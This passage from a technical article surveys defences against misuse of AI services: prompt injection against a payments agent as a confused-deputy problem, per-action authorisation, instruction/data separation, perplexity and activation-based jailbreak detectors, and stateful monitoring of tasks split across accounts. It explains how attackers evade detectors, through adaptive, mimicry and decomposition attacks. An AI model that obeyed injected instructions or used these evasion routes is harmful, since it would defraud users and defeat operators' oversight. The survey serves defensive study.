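Banning accounts has a limited effect if the actor has others ready. Alibaba's traffic came through two main pools of accounts, and it quickly moved to the second when Anthropic banned the nearly 5,000 accounts in the first. Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind suspicious accounts so that it can act against all of them together. It can also require users to verify their identity when it detects signs of resale or access from an unsupported country. These checks make fraudulent accounts harder to replace, but resellers also use keys stolen from real customers, who may pass them.

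The US agencies advise AI companies to watch for new accounts that immediately reach maximum usage and for individual subscriptions with the traffic of a large business. They also recommend that model vendors, cloud platforms and resellers compare their data, since the campaigns spread requests across all of them to avoid detection by any one of them. Mass sign-ups are a greater problem for a public product that lets anyone register than for a gateway that serves only employees, because the company issues employee accounts itself.

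### The confused deputy

An attacker can use prompt injection to misuse an agent's permissions without stealing its key. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, after an incident in the 1970s at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler there that let users name a file for its debugging output.

The compiler also had permission to update the system's billing file, which ordinary users couldn't change. UT Austin's lecture slides *The Confused Deputy* explain that a user could name the billing file as the place to write the debugging information. The operating system checked only the compiler's permission, not the user's, so it let the compiler overwrite the billing records.

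The accounts agent in the earlier example has the same weakness. Suppose a supplier's e-mail contains hidden instructions to pay a different bank account, and the agent follows them. It requests the payment with its own valid key, uses a tool it is allowed to call, and stays within its daily limit, so the gateway's access rules don't block the request.

The incident convinced Hardy that computer systems needed capabilities, which are tokens that both identify a resource and grant the right to use it. If the user had needed to supply a capability for the debugging file, the compiler couldn't have used its own permission on the user's behalf. The problem is harder to fix in a language model, because instructions and data reach it as one stream of text. The NCSC, Britain's national cybersecurity agency, therefore describes prompt injection as exploiting an "inherently confusable deputy". According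 to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, the agency advises developers to reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack instead of hoping for a complete fix. It warns that a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

### Authorising each action

Checking the details of every tool call can limit the impact. In the following invented example, the accounts agent may pay only bank accounts in the company's supplier register, and only for an open order. A person must approve payments above $5,000.

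| Payment the agent requests | Rule: the agent may use the payment tool | Rules for each payment |
|---|---|---|
| $1,200 to a registered account for an open order | passes | passes |
| $1,200 to an account number from an e-mail | passes | blocked |
| $9,000 to a registered account for an open order | passes | needs approval |
| $1,200 to a registered account for goods that a forged e-mail says have arrived | passes | passes |

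The detailed rules prevent the theft in the second row even if nothing detects the injection that caused it. They don't prevent the mistake in the last row, where the payment meets every condition but the goods never arrived. They also delay legitimate work, because someone has to register each new supplier before the agent can pay it. If staff have to approve too many payments, they may stop reading them carefully.

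Writing such rules is practical for payments but harder for a general-purpose agent with dozens of tools. A research system called Task Shield checks more broadly whether each instruction and tool call contributes to the user's stated goal. According to *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026), 2.07% of attacks succeeded against Task Shield in AgentDojo, the simulated office that Nasr and colleagues also used. Its utility, a measure of how well the agent still did its users' tasks, was 69.79%.

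The undefended agent in Nasr and colleagues' tests completed 74% of ordinary tasks, but the two studies aren't similar enough for the difference to show how much Task Shield reduces task completion. The 2.07% attack success rate may also understate the risk. Task Shield has to interpret language to decide whether an action serves a goal, so an adaptive attacker can look for an injection that appears to serve it. Most of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues tested also had near-zero attack success rates until the attacks were adapted to them.

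### Separating instructions from data

A model that never followed instructions in the data it processes would remove much of the problem. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists building such a model as an open research problem. Researchers still need to define the separation between instructions and data precisely, and they don't know whether it is practical to build a model that provably respects it.

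Debenedetti and colleagues avoid the need for such a model in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Their system, CaMeL, uses a privileged language model that reads only trusted instructions and a quarantined one that handles untrusted data. A custom interpreter carries out the agent's steps and enforces rules on what the agent may do with each piece of data.

For example, a user might ask the accounts agent to pay today's invoice from a printing firm. The privileged model reads only that request and plans three steps: find the e-mail, extract the amount and account number, and make the payment. The quarantined model reads the e-mail and returns the two values, but can't call any tools. If the e-mail contains hidden instructions to export the supplier list, that step can't enter the plan because the privileged model never reads the e-mail.

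The e-mail can still supply a false account number, and the interpreter will stop the payment only if someone has written a rule that account numbers must come from the supplier register. The design is meant to provide provable security, but the guarantee can cover only the steps the agent takes and where its data may go, not whether the information in an e-mail is true.

The separation also makes some tasks difficult. If a user asks the agent to follow the instructions in an e-mail from the IT department, the privileged model can't plan the steps without knowing what the e-mail contains. Letting the e-mail determine the steps would make the task possible, but would also let an injection control the agent.

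Agents that save results between requests are also vulnerable to text that an attacker plants during one task and that can take effect in a later one. *SPA* (2026) presents a design that makes a complete plan before any tool runs and labels saved results so that restrictions on their use carry over to later requests. In tests, strong enforcement again involved a trade-off between security and usefulness.

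A company has to build this separation into the agent itself, because gateway rules alone can't enforce it. When an agent requests a payment, the gateway can check the tool's name, the amount and the account number. But it can't determine whether the account number came from the register or from an e-mail unless the agent's software reports the source.

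## Detecting an unusual request

Anomaly detection compares requests with legitimate traffic, so it can catch an attack that nobody has described yet. Operators build pattern lists, sets of example prompts and guard models around what they already want to stop.

### From normal traffic to a threshold

The operator first collects a sample of legitimate requests, such as a month of questions to a helpdesk assistant. If any attacks are left in the sample, the detector learns to accept similar ones.

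The operator then chooses features, which are numbers computed from each request. Some are simple, such as the request's length, and others come from a neural network, such as embeddings. A detector can't detect a difference that its features don't capture. *SoK* sorts detectors by whether they observe the request, the answer or the model's internal state.

The operator then fits a model of normal behavior, which describes the values these features usually take in legitimate requests. The simplest model is an average and a measure of spread. The detector scores each new request by how far it departs from the model.

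To set the threshold, the operator scores a second sample of legitimate requests that weren't used to fit the model. For a false positive rate of 1% and a sample of 1,000 requests, the threshold is a score that only ten of them exceed. This fixes the false positive rate in advance if future traffic resembles the sample, but the true positive rate still depends on attacks the operator hasn't seen. Very low false positive rates require large samples, because at 0.1% a threshold based on 1,000 requests depends on a single request.

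A classifier trained on known attacks needs examples of both attacks and harmless requests. For instance, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, fed open models a mixture of harmless prompts and jailbreaks, extracted patterns from the models' activations, and trained a small classifier on the labeled patterns to separate the two groups. Such a classifier can miss most attacks of a kind missing from its training data, as the DeBERTa classifier did with obfuscated prompts. An anomaly detector draws its boundary around legitimate requests alone, so new attacks are not inherently harder for it to detect than old ones. But it also flags harmless requests that fall outside the boundary.

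### Perplexity

One of the first features that researchers tried on jailbreaks was perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, so it can also report how probable the actual next token was. For a text $x$ of $t$ tokens,

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x)=\exp\left[-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log p(x_i\mid x_{<i})\right],$$

where $p(x_i\mid x_{<i})$ is the probability of token $i$ given the tokens before it. If a text has three tokens with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4. The text is as surprising, on average, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time.

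In 2023, a new type of jailbreak made perplexity look promising as a way to detect attacks. A program searched for a string of characters that, when added to a forbidden request, got the model to answer it. The strings it found looked like gibberish. In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) generated about 1,400 of these attacks and measured their perplexity with GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019. Nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000.

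Alon and Kamfonas compared the attacks with about 175,000 ordinary prompts, some of which had ten times the perplexity of the attacks. High perplexity was most common among single words and short phrases, especially when they contained code, mathematics, misspellings or languages other than English. A perplexity threshold alone would therefore have raised many false alarms.

The gibberish attacks were usually long, whereas many of the harmless prompts with extreme perplexity scores were very short. A classifier that used both perplexity and length caught 355 of the 359 gibberish attacks in the test set. It caught none of the 23 jailbreaks that people had written, because these read like ordinary text. The classifier was also trained on labelled attacks, so it wasn't strictly an anomaly detector.

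*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) tests two perplexity filters, one that measures the whole prompt and one that measures it in windows of ten tokens. Windows help because averaging over a long text can hide a short burst of gibberish. Suppose a prompt contains 80 fluent tokens with an average negative log probability of 3 and 20 tokens of gibberish with an average of 8. The average for the whole prompt is 4, a perplexity of about 55, while a window that contains only gibberish has a perplexity of nearly 3,000.

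Both filters stopped at least 99% of the gibberish attacks. The plain filter wrongly flagged an average of 6% of ordinary instructions. The windowed filter wrongly flagged an average of 9%, ranging from 2% to 16% depending on the model. Jain and colleagues considered it untenable to block so many legitimate requests and suggested sending flagged requests to other checks.

The paper also tested attacks designed to keep perplexity low as well as succeed. These nearly always passed the plain filter, but only about a fifth passed the windowed one, and pushing harder for low perplexity made the attacks ineffective. The paper attributed this to the weakness of the search programs available at the time and left open whether better ones would follow.

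### Combining features in one distance

An anomaly detector can use length and perplexity together without any examples of attacks. A common way to combine features is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from a cloud of normal points, taking the cloud's shape into account. For a request with features $x$,

$$d(x)=\sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)},$$

where $\mu$ is the average of the normal requests and $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. With a single feature, $d$ is the number of standard deviations from the average. With two features, let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be the number of standard deviations by which each exceeds its average, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between them. The formula then becomes

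$$d^2=\frac{z_1^2-2\rho z_1z_2+z_2^2}{1-\rho^2}.$$

In this invented example, requests to a helpdesk assistant average 40 words, with a standard deviation of 20. The logarithm of their perplexity averages 4.0, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The correlation between the two is −0.8, because short requests tend to be more surprising. The operator scores 1,000 more legitimate requests, and ten have a distance above 3.0, so a threshold of 3.0 gives a false positive rate of 1%.

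| Request | Words | Log perplexity | Distance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A terse fault report | 10 | 4.75 | 1.6 | passes |
| A forbidden request with gibberish added | 70 | 4.75 | 4.7 | flagged |
| A harmless question with an error log pasted in | 80 | 5.00 | 6.3 | flagged |
| A polite request for help reading a colleague's mail | 50 | 3.80 | 0.5 | passes |

The first two requests are each 1.5 standard deviations from the average on both features. For the fault report, $z_1=-1.5$ and $z_2=1.5$, so $d^2=0.9/0.36=2.5$. For the gibberish attack, $z_1=z_2=1.5$, so $d^2=8.1/0.36=22.5$. The detector separates them because surprising text is normal in short requests but rare in long ones.

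It does badly on the other two. The error log gets a higher score than the attack, while the request to read a colleague's mail is closer to the average than most legitimate requests. Changing the threshold can't fix this, because any threshold low enough to flag the mail request would also flag the error log and most of the helpdesk's other traffic.

### How perplexity varies by attack

*LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2025) measures how well perplexity separates several types of jailbreak from harmless prompts. It reports the area under the curve (AUC), which summarises a detector's performance over all thresholds. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

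The table shows the range of results for attacks on six open models with 7 or 13 billion parameters. The AdvPrompter row covers only four of them because that attack rarely succeeded against the other two.

| Type of attack | AUC of perplexity |
|---|---|
| Gibberish added to the request | 0.96–0.99 |
| Readable text evolved by a search program (AutoDAN) | 0.70–0.82 |
| Readable text written by another language model (AdvPrompter) | 0.34–0.69 |
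| Handwritten, in forms that safety training covers poorly | about 0.68 |
| Handwritten, setting the model's instructions against its safety training | 0.49–0.53 |
| Request in cipher, with a fixed format and examples | 0.01–0.03 |

Even the better results for readable text would be hard to use. On one model, perplexity had an AUC of 0.82 against AutoDAN. At the threshold Chen and colleagues report, it caught 93% of the attacks but also flagged 30% of the harmless prompts.

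One group of handwritten attacks had an AUC near 0.5, which means that an attack in that group was about as likely to score below a harmless prompt as above it. The cipher attacks had an AUC near zero because their perplexity was lower than that of the harmless prompts in at least 97% of comparisons. A filter that blocks high-perplexity text would therefore block the harmless prompts first. Chen and colleagues attribute the low perplexity to the attack's fixed format and examples, which make most of the text predictable.

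In that case, the score could still be used by reversing the rule to flag unusually predictable text, which would give an AUC of at least 0.97. But the reversed rule would get gibberish almost entirely wrong, and an operator who hadn't seen the attack wouldn't know which rule to use. Flagging both extremes could catch both attacks, but it would also flag the repetitive text that many legitimate applications generate from templates.

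Chen and colleagues' own detector checks how confident the model is in the first token of its reply, because this confidence tends to be lower for jailbreaks. A gateway can use this method with a hosted model if the vendor returns token probabilities, as OpenAI did for the version of ChatGPT in the tests. The detector's AUC against AutoDAN ranged from 0.75 to 0.96. When an attacker with full knowledge of one model and the detector optimised against both, the AUC fell to 0.48, about the level of guessing. The detector did much better against attacks developed in the same way on two other models, with an AUC of about 0.9.

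### Following a request through the model

Perplexity depends on a request's wording, which an attacker can change without changing the request's purpose. The model's activations may reveal more about how it interprets the request. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao et al., June 2026) presents MTK, an anomaly detector that follows those activations from the model's first layer to its last.

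The detector relies on a difference the team observed between harmless prompts and jailbreaks. A harmless prompt's activations usually stay close to those of other harmless prompts throughout the model. A jailbreak wraps a harmful request in text designed to get an answer, and its activations tend to move back and forth, closer to those of harmful requests in some layers and to those of harmless ones in others.

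To measure this, Zhang and colleagues assembled a reference bank of 800 harmless prompts and 800 openly harmful requests, none of them jailbreaks. For each new prompt, MTK does the following at every layer:

1. It takes the activations at the prompt's last token, which combine information from the whole text.
2. It ranks all 1,600 reference prompts by how close their activations are to those of the new prompt.
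3. It records how high the harmless prompts rank. If six harmful requests are closer than any harmless one, the nearest harmless prompt has rank 7. MTK averages the ranks of the ten nearest harmless prompts, so that one odd neighbour doesn't decide the result.

Each prompt's features are a list of ranks, one per layer. Zhang and colleagues use ranks because distances depend on each model's internal coordinates. They fit an isolation forest to the lists from harmless prompts. This standard method repeatedly splits the data at random and gives high anomaly scores to points that end up alone after only a few splits. The threshold for a 5% false positive rate is the score that 95% of the harmless prompts stay below.

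MTK learns its model of normal from harmless prompts only, but it still relies on assumptions about harm because the 800 harmful requests help determine every rank. A high score means that a prompt is unusually close to requests that someone has already labelled harmful, whereas perplexity involves no comparison with such requests.

The team tested MTK on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna. Its AUC, averaged over ten types of jailbreak, was between 0.92 and 0.95 on each model. It had the best result of eight detectors in 31 of the 40 combinations of model and attack, and its lowest AUC was 0.84.

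The AUC again doesn't show how much the detection rate depends on the threshold. The next table shows the share of gibberish attacks that MTK and two earlier detectors, HiddenDetect and HSF, caught at different false positive rates. HiddenDetect compares a prompt's activations with a pattern typical of refusals, and HSF is a classifier applied to the last layer.

| False positive rate | MTK | HiddenDetect | HSF |
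|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 88% | 43% |
| 5% | 93% | 83% | 31% |
| 1% | 74% | 52% | 19% |
| 0.1% | 19% | 3% | 12% |

At the strictest limit on false alarms, MTK missed about four in five attacks. A busy gateway may need a limit that strict, because flagging even a small share of its legitimate traffic can produce more alerts than staff can review.

#### Adaptive attacks on MTK

Zhang and colleagues also attacked each detector with full knowledge of how it worked. HiddenDetect's true positive rate fell to 4% on Llama 2 and to zero on Vicuna, while MTK still caught 76% and 85% of the attacks. The team also counted the attacks that both escaped detection and got a harmful answer. With MTK, these made up 17% of attacks on Llama 2 and 13% on Vicuna, compared with averages of 60% and 88% for four earlier detectors.

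This is a large improvement, but the attacks may not have been the strongest possible. They relied on gradients, which can't target ranks directly because ranks change in jumps, so the team had to use three smoother substitutes. Jain and colleagues noted in 2023 that some defences for image classifiers had stalled gradient-based attacks in a similar way, until attackers modified their search. Two of the methods that Nasr and colleagues used against their twelve defences, reinforcement learning and evolutionary search, don't need gradients. The MTK results provide little evidence about attacks of that kind.

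#### Harmless requests that look malicious

A shopkeeper who asks about common shoplifting methods to prevent theft uses much the same words as a thief. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary prompts, MTK flagged 2% of such harmless look-alikes and caught 95% of gibberish attacks. SelfDefend, which uses a language model to judge requests, caught 99% of the attacks but flagged 55% of the look-alikes.

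The 2% figure probably makes MTK look better than it is. Its reference bank included 200 look-alikes from OR-Bench, the same benchmark that supplied the test prompts, so the result mainly shows that MTK can learn to accept a familiar style of look-alike. Zhang and colleagues also gave the other detectors OR-Bench examples, which reduced their false alarms, but most of them then caught fewer attacks. SelfDefend was an exception, flagging 26% of the look-alikes and still catching 99% of the attacks.

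#### Use at a gateway

All four models date from 2023 or 2024 and are far smaller than today's leading models, so it is unknown whether the leading models show the same pattern. MTK also needs activations from every layer, so a gateway to a hosted model can't use it directly, just as it can't use a probe.

Such a gateway could run a small open model alongside the hosted one and apply MTK to the small model. But the small model's activations might not reflect how the hosted model reacts to a request. If the small model couldn't decode a disguised request, for example, there might be no shift between harmful and harmless neighbours to detect.

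### Unusual is not the same as harmful

An anomaly score measures how rare something is in the sample of normal traffic. Rarity can be quite separate from harm, as Jain and colleagues' perplexity filters show. The team set the thresholds at the highest perplexity in a collection of openly harmful requests, so that none of them would trigger the filters without an added attack string. The filters were meant to detect the string, and the model was expected to refuse the request.

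Pretexts like those in the criminals' logs can pass as well, because legitimate testers may use the same wording. The detector can also wrongly flag people whose legitimate requests are rare. Suppose a gateway receives 10,000 legitimate requests, 200 of them in Persian, and the detector flags 60 of the Persian requests and 40 of the others. The overall false positive rate is 1%, as the operator intended, but an operator who checks only that rate won't notice that it is 30% for Persian requests and about 0.4% for the rest.

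Fitting a separate model for each application or language can reduce this problem. Pasted error logs, for example, are unusual at a general helpdesk but routine for an assistant that serves programmers. But each model then has less data to learn from. If an operator calibrates a threshold to flag 1% of 200 legitimate requests, it depends on only the two highest scores.

### Imitating normal traffic

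An attacker can also make a harmful request look normal. Wagner and Soto named this a mimicry attack in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (2002) and tried it on pH, a detector that monitors the calls a program makes to the operating system. The detector learns which short sequences of calls occur in normal use and counts any it hasn't seen before.

Wagner and Soto trained pH on two days of normal activity by a file server and confirmed that it detected a known attack. They then wrote a program to search for a version of the attack made entirely of sequences that pH classified as normal. The program found one that spread a few harmful steps among more than a hundred calls. This version produced no mismatches when checked against the record of normal behaviour, so even the strictest threshold would have let it through. Once they had written the program, the search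 took only a few hours.

The researchers tested only one attack on one program, and they didn't carry it out in full. To avoid the detector, they also had to give up the original attack's goal of interactive control over the machine, because some of its steps never occurred in normal use. They added a hidden administrator account instead. That is still a serious break-in, but it shows that having to imitate normal use can limit what an attacker can do.

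The same has happened with perplexity. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) describes low perplexity as a de facto constraint on attacks because perplexity filters are so well established. The filters made one method of attack less useful, but attackers have adapted by using readable text, and the results for AdvPrompter show that perplexity then reveals little.

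To imitate normal traffic, an attacker needs some idea of what it looks like. Wagner and Soto assumed that an attacker could easily learn this for their detector, since the same software behaves much the same way on different machines. Requests to a company's assistant vary more between organisations, so an outsider may have to guess. An employee, or an intruder who has read the gateway's logs, can copy real examples.

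Wagner and Soto advise keeping the record of normal behaviour as small and precise as possible, so that an attacker has fewer ways to pass as normal. This suits an assistant that only handles invoices, where a request for anything else stands out. It is much less useful for a general-purpose chatbot, whose users legitimately ask about almost everything.

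## Detecting an unusual history of requests

An attacker who makes every request look ordinary may still leave an unusual history. Someone searching for a request that passes sends many near-copies of it, some of which the filter blocks. If an attacker splits a forbidden task into harmless pieces, the requests together make up that task. Stateful monitoring looks for these patterns by judging each request together with earlier ones from the same account, session or cluster (a group of similar requests, which may come from many accounts).

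*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) gives the example of fraudsters who used language models to apply for remote jobs under false identities. The fraudsters asked for cover letters and answers to interview questions, as honest applicants do. One such request would look ordinary, but requests from one account under a dozen different names would stand out.

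### Near-copies from one account

*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) presents a method of this kind for image classifiers. The attacker wants to alter a picture so slightly that it looks the same to a person but the classifier mislabels it. Because the attacker sees only the labels, finding the right alteration takes thousands of queries, most of them small variations on earlier ones.

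The service stores each account's recent queries as vectors. An embedding model for pictures, called the encoder, produces similar vectors for pictures that look alike, even if someone has rotated or brightened one of them. For a new query $x$, the service finds the $k$ stored queries closest to it, $N_k(x)$, and computes their average distance from it:

$$d_k(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j\in N_k(x)}\lVert E(x)-E(x_j)\rVert,$$

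where $E$ is the encoder. The service raises an alarm if $d_k(x)$ falls below a threshold. Chen, Carlini and Wagner used $k=50$ and a threshold that would flag 0.1% of ordinary pictures.

The same rule can be applied to text. In this invented example, a company assistant uses $k=3$ and a threshold of 0.5.

| Sender of the new request | Distances to the three nearest | Average | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
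| Employee with varied questions | 2.1, 2.4, 3.0 | 2.5 | passes |
| Attacker rewording a blocked request | 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.3 | alarm |
| Clerk who has every invoice summarised | 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 | 0.2 | alarm |
| Attacker with many accounts | 0.3, 2.2, 2.6 | 1.7 | passes |

The rule flags the clerk because it measures repetition, and much legitimate work is repetitive. It misses the last attacker because each account has only one similar request.

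In the tests on pictures, two standard attacks eventually succeeded every time, but one triggered 288 alarms on average and the other 6,377. Both triggered one alarm per 51 queries, the highest rate possible, because the rule requires 50 stored queries for comparison and the service cleared the account's history after each alarm. If every alarm closes an account, the attacker needs hundreds or thousands of accounts to produce one altered picture. The team also adapted the attacks to disguise the similarity between queries. With the most effective disguise, the attack succeeded in 76% of trials and still triggered 97 alarms on average.

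The method can't detect an attacker who develops the altered picture on a similar classifier of their own, because the service receives only the finished picture. For the same reason, it can't detect an attacker who tests requests on a private copy of a guard model.

*Blacklight* (2020) argued that an earlier detection method catches only a small share of an attack's queries, so someone with many accounts can continue the attack. Blacklight compares each query with a store shared by all accounts and rejects close matches, regardless of who sent them. According to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023), this cut the success rate of leading attacks to as low as 0%. But *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) found that attackers could learn how a detector measures similarity from which queries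 it blocks, and use this to raise their success rate from almost zero to almost 100%.

A fixed security camera causes false alarms, as the clerk does, because its successive frames look alike. To reduce such alarms, *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) adds a second check that uses the classifier's confidence scores. An attacker chooses each query in response to earlier answers, so the scores follow a pattern over time that camera frames shouldn't produce. The false positive rate was at most 6%, compared with 42% for earlier detectors. A gateway might similarly check whether a user rewords a request after every block, although honest users also rephrase questions that a filter has wrongly refused.

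Language models make the problem harder, according to *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (2026). An attacker can reword a request freely, so the detector has to compare meanings. Honest users often send similar requests too, so it must also judge whether a group of similar requests is harmful. And it has to cover every account, because the attacker can use many.

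### Counting flags

A simpler signal is how many of an account's requests the ordinary filter has flagged. Suppose the filter wrongly flags 1% of legitimate requests, and the operator reviews any account with ten flags in its last 200 requests. A typical employee would average two flags. If the flags are independent, the chance of reaching ten is about 1 in 25,000. An attacker running an automated search would usually reach ten within a few dozen requests.

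Some users will have a high count for innocent reasons. A malware analyst whose requests trigger the filter 10% of the time can expect 20 flags in 200 requests, and will almost certainly reach the limit.

An attacker can also dilute the flags with harmless requests. Adding 100 harmless requests for every flagged attempt leaves about four flags in every 200 requests, two of them false alarms. But 1,000 attempts would take about 100,000 requests, which may be an unusual volume for one account.

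Counting flags doesn't help with a split task if the filter flags none of its pieces.

### Tasks split into harmless pieces

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues measured how much an attacker gains by splitting a task and how well a defender can detect it. Their attacker has a weak model without safeguards and access to a strong model with safeguards. The weak model divides the task, the strong model answers the pieces, and the weak model combines the answers. For a set of harmful tasks $T$, the attacker's gain, called uplift, is

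$$\Delta(T)=r_{\text{attack}}(T)-r_{\text{weak}}(T),$$

where $r_{\text{attack}}$ is the share of tasks completed with the strong model's help and $r_{\text{weak}}$ is the share the weak model completes alone.

Most existing test questions couldn't show uplift, because weak models could answer them or strong models didn't refuse them. The team therefore generated 4,800 candidates and kept only those that several capable models answered identically, safety-trained models refused, and weak models usually got wrong. About 1% met these criteria, leaving 50 multiple-choice questions in biology and some more in cybersecurity.

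GPT-5 got 1.3% of the biology questions right when asked directly, because it refused nearly all of them. Splitting the questions raised its score to 45.3%, and training the weak model to split them better raised it to 50.6%. The best conventional jailbreak reached 18.7%. Splitting had no such advantage against models that were easier to jailbreak, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. The test had only fifty questions, and choosing the right answers does not show that someone could carry out an attack.

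Results also vary between models on longer tasks. *Magnet* (2026) tested nine models on tasks split across separate sessions and found an average attack success rate of 37.4%, but splitting made little difference for some models. How often real attackers split tasks this way is unknown. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) points out that estimating this would require private usage logs.

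Brown and colleagues tested whether a detector could distinguish pieces of the refused questions from pieces of other questions that models answer freely. They then simulated users with histories of 10 to 400 requests. For each user, the monitor kept the 30 requests that a guard model had scored as most suspicious and gave them together to a classifier. The table shows the AUC, where 0.5 is equivalent to random guessing.

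| Classifier | One request at a time | Most suspicious requests together |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B, as published | 0.60 | – |
| Llama Guard 3 8B, trained on split tasks | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.71 | 0.86 |

The history helped the larger model much more, perhaps because seeing how the requests fit together takes some reasoning. The monitor keeps the most suspicious requests, however old they are. If it kept only the latest ones, an attacker could push the earlier parts of the attack out of the history by sending enough harmless filler. Filler could still raise the false positive rate considerably.

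A monitor also has to detect misuse in time. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) tested 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 transcripts. The monitors that judged an agent's actions recognised split tasks well, with an AUC of 0.95, but every monitor was poor at locating the point where the task became harmful. An alarm raised after the last piece has been answered may get the account closed, but it comes too late to keep the answers from the attacker.

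### Clustering requests from many accounts

A history kept for each account won't reveal a task split across accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav et al., 2026) cites a campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, in which attackers used Claude Code against thirty targets. They divided the work into small tasks that looked like routine defensive checks, and Anthropic identified the campaign by combining evidence from separate sessions.

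The monitor that Brown, Bhargav and colleagues built tries to do this while requests are still arriving. An ordinary monitor first gives each request a suspicion score between 0 and 1. The system then embeds the request along with its conversation and adds it to the cluster with the nearest centre, or starts a new cluster if none is close enough. When the highest scores in a cluster add up to more than a threshold, a language model reads the related conversations together and decides whether to refuse the current request.

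For example, suppose the gateway blocks any single request that scores 0.8 or more and reviews a cluster when its four highest scores total more than 1.6. Four accounts in the same cluster each send a request that scores 0.45. Each request would pass on its own, but the scores total 1.8, so the fourth request triggers a review.

Comparing a request with cluster centres is much faster than comparing it with every earlier conversation, and the language model reads only a few cases. About 99% of requests therefore had almost no extra delay.

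The team tested the monitor by hiding split cybersecurity tasks in ordinary traffic from coding agents and web chats. A campaign counted as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests.

| Harmless traffic, relative to attack traffic | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | one conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 times | with clustering | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
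| 100 times | one conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 times | with clustering | 65.8% | 1.47% |

Clustering also caught attacks about 30% earlier. It remained useful when there was 100 times as much harmless traffic as attack traffic, though the monitor performed much better at ten times. On a large public service, the ratio may be far higher.

Six people who could see the monitor's scores and clusters then attacked it for two months. They found that changing vocabulary could spread one campaign's requests across neighbouring clusters and delay the review. Ambiguous requests also stayed in memory too long and caused false alarms. The final version checks several related clusters together and removes duplicates. To the team's surprise, the monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because the attackers reused variants of the same request across accounts.

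*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) does not use identity at all. The pieces of one task can concern different subjects, so a standard embedding model may place them far apart. TwinGate trains an encoder on known malicious tasks until the pieces of each task get similar vectors, then blocks a new request if its vector is close enough to that of any earlier request. This alone would cause many false alarms on repetitive work, so a second encoder first checks whether a request is nearly identical to an earlier one. If it is, TwinGate repeats the earlier decision, so the clerk with the invoices would keep getting through as long as the first summary had passed.

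TwinGate blocked at least one piece of more than 76% of the malicious tasks that weren't in its training data, with a false positive rate below 0.2%. The harmless requests in the test came from general collections of instructions, and few of the people who wrote them would have needed the same information as an attacker.

### When the attacker's accounts can't be linked

Bowen Sun, TwinGate's first author, also led *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which considers an attacker who uses accounts that the service can't link and combines the answers elsewhere. To find out what any defence could achieve, Sun and colleagues imagine an ideal defender with unlimited computing power. It sees every request so far, knows exactly which ones the service can link, and understands precisely what each answer would provide, but it doesn't know who will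 combine the answers.

If three accounts each ask for a different piece of a forbidden task, they may belong to one attacker or to three strangers. The service receives the same requests in both cases, so any rule it follows will treat both cases the same way. This limit applies even to an ideal defence, so a real one, which has less information, can't do better.

#### Familiar and unfamiliar users

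The protection an ideal defender can offer depends on how often honest users request the same pieces as the attacker. Suppose 20 honest requests ask for the first piece, 30 for the second and 50 for the third, while the attacker asks for each piece once from a new account. Withholding any one piece stops the attack, so the best choice is to withhold the first, which refuses the fewest honest requests.

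If all the honest requests also come from new accounts, nothing distinguishes the attacker's request for that piece from the other 20. To be certain of stopping the attack, the defender has to block all 20, which is 20% of the honest requests. It can also block the piece only some of the time. If $d$ honest requests ask for the rarest piece and the defender is willing to block $B$ honest requests on average, the lowest attack success rate it can achieve is

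$$1-\frac{B}{d}\qquad(0\le B\le d).$$

With a limit of 1% on wrongful blocks, $B$ is 1 and the attack still succeeds 95% of the time.

Suppose the same 20 honest requests all come from one account that asks for the piece regularly. The defender can block each account's first request for it and allow later ones. This blocks one honest request, or 1%, and stops an attacker who asks only once. In the study's data, complete protection against a single attempt required blocking about 0.8% of the honest requests when they came from recognisable groups and 17.5% when each user appeared under a fresh identity.

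#### Why retries remove the advantage

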